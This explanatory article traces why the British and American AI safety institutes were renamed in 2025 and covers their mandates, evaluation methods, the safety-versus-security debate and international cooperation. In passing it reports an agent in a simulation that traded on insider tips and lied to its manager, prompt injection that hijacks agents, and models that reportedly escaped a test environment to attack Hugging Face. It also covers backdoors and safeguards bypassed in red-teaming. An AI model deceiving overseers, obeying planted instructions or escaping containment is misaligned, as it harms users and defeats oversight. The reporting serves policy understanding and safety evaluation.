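# The 2025 renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, and what it means for international cooperation

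## What were the AI safety institutes set up to do?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the same summit in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union had formed an international network around such bodies. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. How much the changes matter depends on what the institutes were for and what their founders meant by "safety" and "security".

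### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a speech there, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced an American institute and promised a formal partnership with the British one, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. Britain founded its own institute by making permanent a temporary research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started in April 2023 with £100 million. Ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as it was still needed.

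The Commerce Department placed the American institute inside its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's duties followed from an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed earlier the same week. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could test for emerging risks. Congress had not written the institute into law, so each administration could set its name and remit. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to establish it in law, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from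 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### The British mandate

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the fullest early account of what such a body was for. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government argued for a public body because the companies that built the most advanced systems ran most of the evaluations themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. It also argued that only a government could run some tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge about national security. The government made this case well before "security" appeared in the British institute's name or "standards" in the American one's.

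The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out foundational research, and exchange information voluntarily with companies, academics, other parts of government and other countries. The research could include what an evaluation can and cannot establish, or approaches to safer systems that industry had neglected. The government thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary between AI companies, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they tell one another. The institute also housed the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

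Its early evaluations were to cover four kinds of risk:

- *Misuse*: a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, for example to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire a biological or chemical weapon.
- *Societal harms*: biased outputs, manipulation, loss of privacy, psychological effects on users, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- *Unsafe systems*: the protections around a model fail, because users can break its safeguards or because its developer has not secured the model itself.
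- *Loss of control*: a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Warning signs include an ability to deceive human operators, to copy itself, or to adapt when people try to intervene.

This was a wide remit for a new organisation, and the staff soon narrowed it. By February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) limited the work on misuse to two fields where the staff thought large-scale harm was plausible: chemistry and biology, and offensive cyber operations. The institute kept societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards in its remit.

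### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. The UK AI Safety Institute described four evaluation techniques, and its first results illustrate each one. The scores are for models from 2023 or earlier and are long out of date.

The cheapest technique is an automated set of questions. The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such a test is broad but shallow, so it is mainly useful for showing what to examine more closely.

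Red-teaming comes next. People with relevant expertise spend time trying to break a model's safeguards. The institute, working with the company Faculty AI, found that basic prompting got past the safeguards immediately and got the model to help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

A human uplift study measures how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as a search engine. The comparison matters because a model that repeats what anyone can look up adds little danger. The institute found that in many cases models and search engines gave much the same information. Models sometimes did better by coaching the user through problems, but they were often wrong and could leave a novice worse off. Proper uplift studies are hard to run. An early project on cyberattacks, with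 the security firm Trail of Bits, relied on expert judgement and had no baseline of people working unaided.

The fourth technique tests agents, meaning AI systems that plan, use tools and act with little supervision. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, built a simulation in which an agent managed a company's share portfolio. The researchers told the agent that insider trading was illegal, pressured it with news that the company might fail, and then gave it an insider tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied when its simulated manager asked whether it had inside information. The institute added that one demonstration in a simplified environment cannot be used to estimate how often agents would behave this way in real use.

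These tests do not produce a pass or a fail. The institute declined to call any system "safe", took no responsibility for a company's decision to release one, and described itself as a supplementary layer of oversight. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that "safety" in debates about AI rarely means what it means in fields such as defence, and that broad tests of capability are displacing established safety assessments. This criticism applies less to the institute than to anyone who treats an evaluation as a safety certificate, because the institute had stated in writing that its evaluations were not certificates.

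### Access without legal powers

The institutes needed developers to give them models to test before release, but neither could compel a company to do so. In Britain, leading AI companies had promised the Prime Minister that they would give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government hoped to extend this to the institute.

On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner in suggesting safety improvements to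 the companies.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. A company could therefore hold back a model, or send it too late for thorough testing, without breaking the law. CSIS compared the institutes to the US highway safety agency, whose crash-test ratings became a selling point for carmakers. The comparison is a little generous, because the highway agency also sets binding standards and can test cars that are already on sale, whereas an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers. To test an unreleased model, an institute depends on the developer's goodwill and has to offer something in return, such as weapons expertise that the company cannot hire. It does not need that goodwill to test open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them.

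### Safety and security

The founders used both "safety" and "security", and researchers disagree on where one ends and the other begins. The most common test is intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security, and they illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To detect errors caused by noise, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

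The same contrast applies to AI. Accidents happen at fairly steady rates, so engineers can estimate their probability from past data. Attackers, however, look for weak spots. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that lead to it. People who work on security therefore plan for the worst case.

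One way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. Safety means preventing harm that nobody intended, while security means preventing harm that an adversary intends, whether by using an AI system or by attacking it. For example, a chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is a safety problem, while a criminal who bypasses a chatbot's filters to make it write malicious code is a security problem.

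Agent hijacking is both a safety problem and a security problem. CAISI describes how an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that the agent will read, causing the agent to send out its user's private data or to download and run malicious code. The attack is deliberate, which makes it a matter of security, but it works because the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from other text. This design flaw could cause trouble even without an attacker. Lin and colleagues count poor checking of inputs among the safety weaknesses that attackers exploit.

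A second test is the direction of the harm. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) defines safety as whether the system will harm its surroundings, and security as whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. Qi and colleagues make a similar distinction. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ on misuse. If a terrorist uses a model to plan a chemical attack, the harm is intended, so it counts as a security problem under the test of intent. But the system is contributing to harm in its surroundings, so it counts as a safety problem under the test of direction.

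In 2023 the British government defined AI safety as covering harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems themselves against attack, theft and leaks. It put both within the institute's scope. Deliberate misuse was therefore part of the institute's safety work from the beginning, and reclassifying it as security would not by itself give the institute a new task.

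Some languages use the same word for "safety" and "security". Chinese engineers have long translated both as *anquan*, so the British institute's old and new names are identical in that translation. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, opens with the renaming for this reason.

### Where loss of control belongs

The British government first treated loss of control as a kind of accident. Nobody intends to build a system that its operators cannot stop, so if intent is the test, the problem belongs to safety. But a system that deceives its operators and works around their controls has to be contained much as an opponent would be. It may find a single gap in those controls, so security practices are useful however the system works internally.

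*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat a misaligned model, one whose goals and actions depart from what its developers or users intended, as it treats an employee with access to secrets. American rules on insider threats already cover people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency that applied them to AI would not have to decide whether a model can intend anything. It would test the model under adversarial conditions, monitor it continuously once in use, and limit the damage it could do if both precautions failed. The evidence of misaligned behaviour behind the proposal comes mostly from controlled experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not act the same way in ordinary use.

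*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument that lists of threats sorted by type of attack misclassify a model that went wrong in training, because it has no outside attacker. It adds that no test before release can detect such a model. This is true only because the definition requires the model to behave well under evaluation, and real models may be less consistent. Still, an institute that tests only before release would have reason to worry about missing one.

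On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). The attack was clearly a security incident for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was a test that got out of control, so an institute with either "safety" or "security" in its name could reasonably treat the case as its responsibility. Current definitions blur the line further. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes loss of control as something that may undermine national security as well as harm society at large.

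### The international network

Models built in one country reach users in other countries, and few governments have the staff to test them alone. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, leaders representing ten countries and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a shared ambition to build an international network. They wrote that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up common technical resources. The statement commits nobody to these steps, and CSIS observed that it set no specific goals or mechanisms.

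The ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not among the initial members, and the United States announced in September 2024 that Kenya would join. The members' technical experts first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024, and the US institute was the network's first chair. The members dropped the network's original name in December 2025.

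NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* quotes part of the mission statement the members agreed on, which describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". Members would work towards a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them, with attention to differences of language and culture. They would also encourage an approach to safety that let countries at every stage of development share in the benefits of AI. The four priorities were research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries in the exchange of information. Governments and foundations also committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices.

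Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a first joint test. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that all three institutes could access. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text, and its abilities in several languages. They learned mainly that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation can change the result.

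On the day the meeting opened, the US institute also launched a taskforce to test AI models for dangers related to nuclear, biological and chemical security, cyberattacks and conventional military use. Its members all came from US government bodies: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

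## What did Britain change when it renamed its institute?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI and announced closer work with defence and cyber security bodies. He also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but that its work would not change. These two statements are hard to reconcile because the institute's 2023 mandate had included bias.

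Formally, the change was small. The UK government's register of organisations lists the old institute as closed because of a name change and the new one as its successor. Ian Hogarth remained chair. The institute gained no power to block a model, and Kyle assured his audience that its tests were not a barrier to market access.

### What the government announced

On the day of the announcement, the UK government issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle gave a speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

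The most concrete addition was the criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The government had already announced plans to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for that purpose, and the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology at all.

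The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of frontier models, meaning those useful for both ordinary research and weapons. It would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. It is unclear how much of either arrangement was new. The 2023 mandate had already provided for help from the defence and national security community. In the press release, the government described the partnership with Dstl in the future tense, but ten days later Kyle told Onwurah that the institute's staff "collaborate closely" with Dstl.

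Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He said that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that the government needed to scrutinise everyone's models. Earlier in the speech he cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as an example of how suddenly AI can advance, though he did not name it as a target for testing.

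Kyle said the government could not discuss the results of these tests publicly, but he promised to share them "with our allies". In 2023 the UK government had said that the institute would "make its work available to the world". It had planned to share test results with other countries where companies would deploy the models, as long as it could do so safely. Under that plan, a country that used the models but was not a British ally could hope to see some results. Kyle's promise did not cover such a country.

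All four documents exclude bias and free speech from the institute's work, in slightly different words. In the press release, the government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told the Munich audience that the staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counts as discrimination. In a milder statement to Parliament, he said their work "doesn't centre on" such matters.

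Meyer (2025) asked the government where its work on bias would go, and had no reply by the time *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* was published. Kyle answered the question in his letter to Onwurah. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the wider economy adopt AI responsibly. As Kyle described them, neither programme tests frontier models for bias, so that testing no longer appears to be assigned to any programme.

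### The old and new wording, risk by risk

The table compares the risks that the government named in its 2023 mandate with those in the four documents of February 2025.

| Risk | 2023 mandate | February 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named first in every list |
| Cyber-attacks | Named | Named in all four |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Absent | Named, with a new team for criminal misuse |
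| Disinformation and persuasion | Named | Absent |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Outside the institute's focus |
| Psychological harm and loss of privacy | Named | Absent |
| Weak model safeguards | Named | Only in the speech |
| Loss of control | Named | Explicit in the speech, indirect in the letter and statement, absent from the press release |
| AI that helps build more powerful AI | Named | Absent |

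The remit grew in one respect. The 2023 mandate covered cybercrime but not fraud or child sexual abuse. The new team extended the institute's work to ordinary crime, where each offence harms fewer people than a biological weapon might, but the harm is already happening. Kyle gave the example of attackers who impersonated bank officials on a live video call and stole $25 million.

Britain narrowed the institute's focus on societal harms, though bias was the only one ministers explicitly dropped. They didn't mention privacy or psychological effects, and didn't directly mention disinformation. Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which could cover a foreign disinformation campaign but not a chatbot that misleads voters by accident.

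The institute also changed its website, according to Politico, as quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. It replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare". It also replaced "public accountability" as a reason for testing with keeping the public safe and secure. Resilience means how well a society withstands a shock, so the new term is a poor fit for the harm done by a model that routinely treats one group of people worse than another.

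Ministers said freedom of speech was not part of the institute's job, but the 2023 mandate had never mentioned it. The closest items in the mandate were evaluations of large-scale disinformation and research on filter bubbles, in which a personalised assistant shows users only what they already agree with.

The renaming caused the most confusion over loss of control. Someone who read only the press release would conclude that the institute had dropped this risk, since every risk listed there involves a person misusing AI. Meyer, whose article first appeared the evening before the speech, wrote that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI "running amok". The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) concluded that the new focus covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who flies it.

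Kyle's speech contradicts both accounts. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He called the loss of control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work), "catastrophic". He was more guarded in the letter and the statement, where he cited the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio for the possibility that risks come "from the models themselves". Hogarth told reporters that the institute still took the control of such systems seriously. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit, although the government left it out of the document that journalists were most likely to read. The AI Security Institute has since listed alignment and control among its research areas.

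The Center for AI Policy had a stronger case about ordinary malfunction. An AI system that manages a water supply or an electricity grid can fail without any criminal involvement or loss of human control. Kyle mentioned critical infrastructure, but only when discussing risks from autonomous models.

The government also changed what it meant by "security". Its 2023 definition concerned attacks on AI systems themselves, and experts still agree on roughly that meaning, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). In the institute's new name, "security" means the security of the country and its citizens. The press release's examples are all cases of people using AI to harm others, which the government had earlier counted as AI safety.

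### Paris, Washington and the growth agenda

Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said it served economic growth, because businesses adopt only the technologies they trust, and the sooner the government understood the risks, the sooner people could use AI to become richer. None of the four documents mentions the Trump administration as a reason for the change.

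Most commentators looked there anyway, because of that week's AI Action Summit in Paris, which France hosted as a successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The American vice president spoke at the summit on 11 February. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," said Vance (2025) in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, describing AI safety as the title of a conference "a couple of years ago". He spoke about opportunity instead, arguing that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool of censorship. He did allow that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The speech is also part of the background to the American renaming four months later, since Vance was speaking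 for the administration that ran the US institute.

One passage of Vance's speech closely resembles the British announcement. Vance contrasted stopping a predator from preying on a child online, which he supported, with stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Three days later, the British government included child sexual abuse in its institute's focus and excluded freedom of speech. The resemblance may be partly coincidence, because Britain had announced its plans on child abuse tools at the start of the month. But if ministers were responding to Vance, that would explain why they mentioned free speech at all.

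Britain and the United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, France and India, supported. The declaration called for an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). It did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). A minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons for not signing that July.

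The US government did not explain its refusal, and the Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Vance had complained about too much regulation, while Britain said it wanted more in the text about governance and security. Britain's explanation is at least consistent with its renaming an institute after security later the same week. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with.

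Axios (2025) reported the renaming a day early and presented it alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety. Meyer thought that Britain was falling into "lockstep" with Washington, and Transformer described the change as primarily an attempt to please Trump. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) noted that Politico had found echoes of Vance's themes in the institute's edited website. These interpretations all rest on timing and vocabulary, since nobody produced a document or an official citing American pressure as the reason. It is not known whether ministers chose the name before or after Vance spoke.

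Some evidence also suggests that Britain was not simply following the United States. Just before the announcement, according to The Times as quoted in Transformer, Kyle said that he would require leading developers to submit models for testing before release. He was confident that Trump would not object. Twycross wrote in July that the government still intended to legislate. A government that only wanted to copy Vance is unlikely to have promised new rules for American companies. American politics probably influenced the wording of the announcement more than it influenced the institute's tasks.

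The government used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it the day before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could improve online public services, and might later collaborate on scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. A new Sovereign AI unit led the partnership, but the memorandum also commits Anthropic to continue researching AI's capabilities and security risks with the institute. Kyle's department was therefore seeking Anthropic as an economic partner while its institute examined the company's models.

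### Had the focus always been security?

Hogarth said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The 2023 mandate supports both claims, since misuse came first among the four areas for evaluation and national security was one of the main arguments for having a public institute. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also noted that crime and security were already part of the remit.

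But when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute, it promised a wider remit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. One tool the government had in mind would analyse training data for bias. Meyer adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, such as the manipulation of public opinion and biased AI in transport or emergency services.

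The Labour government's wording was inconsistent too. It said in the press release that national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Ten days later, in the statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote that they would "continue to be a driving principle". Security was a large part of the institute's work from the beginning, and may well have been most of it, but ministers had asked for more than that in 2023.

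### Narrower, or closer to defence?

Critics who saw a narrowing therefore had a good case on bias. Birtwistle, quoted in Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, accepted that national security is an essential duty of government and welcomed action on criminal misuse. But he objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope while leaving AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment unexamined. He also warned in The Independent that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. If he is right, Kyle's argument about growth is a reason to keep bias in scope, because people who have suffered from one biased system have reason to distrust the next.

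Some early coverage overstated the change in focus. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats, although chemical and biological weapons come first in the government's list.

Transformer welcomed the narrowing. It argued that joining ethics to safety had made catastrophic risks harder to tackle, since Republicans would reject a whole package because they disliked one part of it. Calling the work "security" might protect it. This is a plausible account of American politics, but it depends on the institute continuing to work on loss of control, which the new name does not obviously cover. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes a more relaxed view from Brad Carson, president of the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who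 said the name may change "but the work needs to go on".

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She warned that such models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that a superficial check "under the banner of security" would clear these systems for military use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The Anthropic agreement, announced in the same press release, lends some support to her call for that separation.

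The documents support only part of this. They bring the institute closer to the defence ministry and the security services, and Kyle chose a security conference for the announcement. But the work with Dstl that they describe is to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and none of them gives the institute the job of approving AI for the armed forces. The former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, later became the institute's interim director, as reported in Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The appointment is evidence of closer ties to intelligence, but not of a role in military procurement.

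## What did the United States change, and why has the name changed twice?

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Kyle's speech in Munich, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept it inside NIST, with its tests for dangerous capabilities, but added two jobs that British ministers did not give their institute: tracking the competition with rival countries and defending American technology against foreign regulation. A presidential order about vocabulary led to the second renaming, in autumn 2026, which did not change the centre's duties.

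### The announcement

On 29 May, the planned new name still included "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release left the body with largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement. On 27 May, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony that people wanted a place to go and ask "Is this a safe model?", though he added that the government was not going to regulate it, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the final announcement, "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. It is unclear who made the change in those few days, or why.

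In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint is a poor fit for an institute that had no legal powers. In his next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The next day Carvao (2025), who writes on AI policy at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

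### Six duties

The department listed six duties. Most of them involve measurement in some way, but they serve different purposes.

Of the six tasks, writing guidelines is the closest to NIST's usual work. The centre is to work out how to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. In 2023 the department also wanted safety standards and ways to authenticate AI-generated content, but neither is in the 2025 list.

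The centre is also to sign voluntary agreements with developers. The department added that it could sign agreements with evaluators too, meaning organisations that test other people's models. The centre is also to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, continuing work the institute began under its 2024 agreements. These evaluations exclude tests that depend on secret knowledge of weapons, but an executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of models, according to the entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

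Comparing American systems with those of adversaries is mainly a trade task. The centre is to assess what both can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". A government may have military reasons for wanting to know how close a rival is, but figures on which country's models people use are market research. They measure how American companies are doing rather than whether any model is dangerous.

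The search for backdoors is a security task. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can miss it. The centre is to look for backdoors, other vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in an American model, for example by tampering with its training data, but the department did not mention this. It did mention finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so the centre could probably check American models for backdoors too. A bad result for a Chinese model also helps that model's American competitors, whatever the reason for the test.

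The department also gave the centre the security task of coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Much of this was already happening, since the institute had launched a taskforce with several of these bodies in November 2024. The department also wanted the centre to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that controls exports of sensitive technology such as advanced chips.

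The remaining duty concerns trade and is the clearest departure from 2023. The centre is to represent American interests abroad, "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Standards matter commercially because a company whose products already follow one has nothing to change, while its competitors may have to redesign theirs. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. This duty puts the centre in an awkward position with the European Union, which regulates American models under its AI Act and belongs to the same international network.

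### What counts as a demonstrable risk

The centre is to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define "demonstrable", which could mean that a tester can show the risk in an experiment or, more strictly, that the risk has already caused harm outside the laboratory. The department's own examples support the looser reading, because concern about AI and biological weapons rests mainly on tests and expert judgement rather than on actual attacks.

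Uplift studies meet the loose standard well. The centre has drafted a guide to them, and NIST is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

Even the loose reading may exclude hazards that nobody has observed yet. Testers cannot demonstrate an ability that only the next generation of models will have, or misalignment that a model never shows during testing. The British institute's original mission to minimise surprise was aimed at cases like these.

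There are still good reasons for the restriction. A small staff cannot test for everything, and reproducible results are harder to dismiss as speculation or politics. But if the centre waits for a demonstration before it studies a hazard, models with the same ability may already be in wide use by the time it can offer advice.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify as demonstrable or speculative. In June 2025 much of the evidence came from experiments like Apollo Research's simulated insider trading, and an official could have called the risk either. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was demonstrable on any reading. The centre has since issued recommended practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST lists among its news, without any need to change the wording of its mandate. But an evaluator who had read the mandate strictly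 would have started work on loss of control only after the attack.

The risk must also concern national security, as well as being "demonstrable." Bias therefore falls outside this duty, even though a tester can easily demonstrate it by changing the name or sex of a job applicant and seeing whether the model's advice changes.

### Before and after the first renaming

Months earlier, in January 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, under which the institute was founded. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, directing his administration to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The institute continued as part of NIST, but the revocation removed the presidential instructions behind its duties.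 The administration also left the institute out of the Paris summit that February, as Axios noted.

In March 2025, before the institute's name changed, Wired reported that NIST had sent a new agreement to the outside researchers who worked with the institute through its AI Safety Consortium. The agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from members, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias" and to economic competitiveness. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reports that NIST later renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, changed its scope and called for new members.

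The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, so the plan cannot have caused the renaming unless its authors had already settled the centre's role. In its own summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations. But the plan also gave the centre a good deal of work. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an entry in an online reference work, counts 17 tasks. The main ones are:

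- evaluating frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers;
- looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, especially those used in critical infrastructure;
- testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions;
- working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models work internally, keeping them under control and making them robust to attack;
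- helping to prepare for AI incidents.

The first two largely repeat Lutnick's list, but the last two go beyond it. DARPA's programme brings the centre into research on control, which Lutnick had not mentioned. The work on incidents covers more than security. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quotes the plan's reason for this work, which is to limit the damage to critical services or infrastructure "if systems fail". Such failures include the ordinary malfunctions that the Center for AI Policy feared Britain had dropped, so these fall within the American centre's remit even though its name no longer includes "safety".

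The plan was ambitious for a small organisation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need several times its budget for the tasks related to preparing for advances in AI.

### Continuity or a change of purpose?

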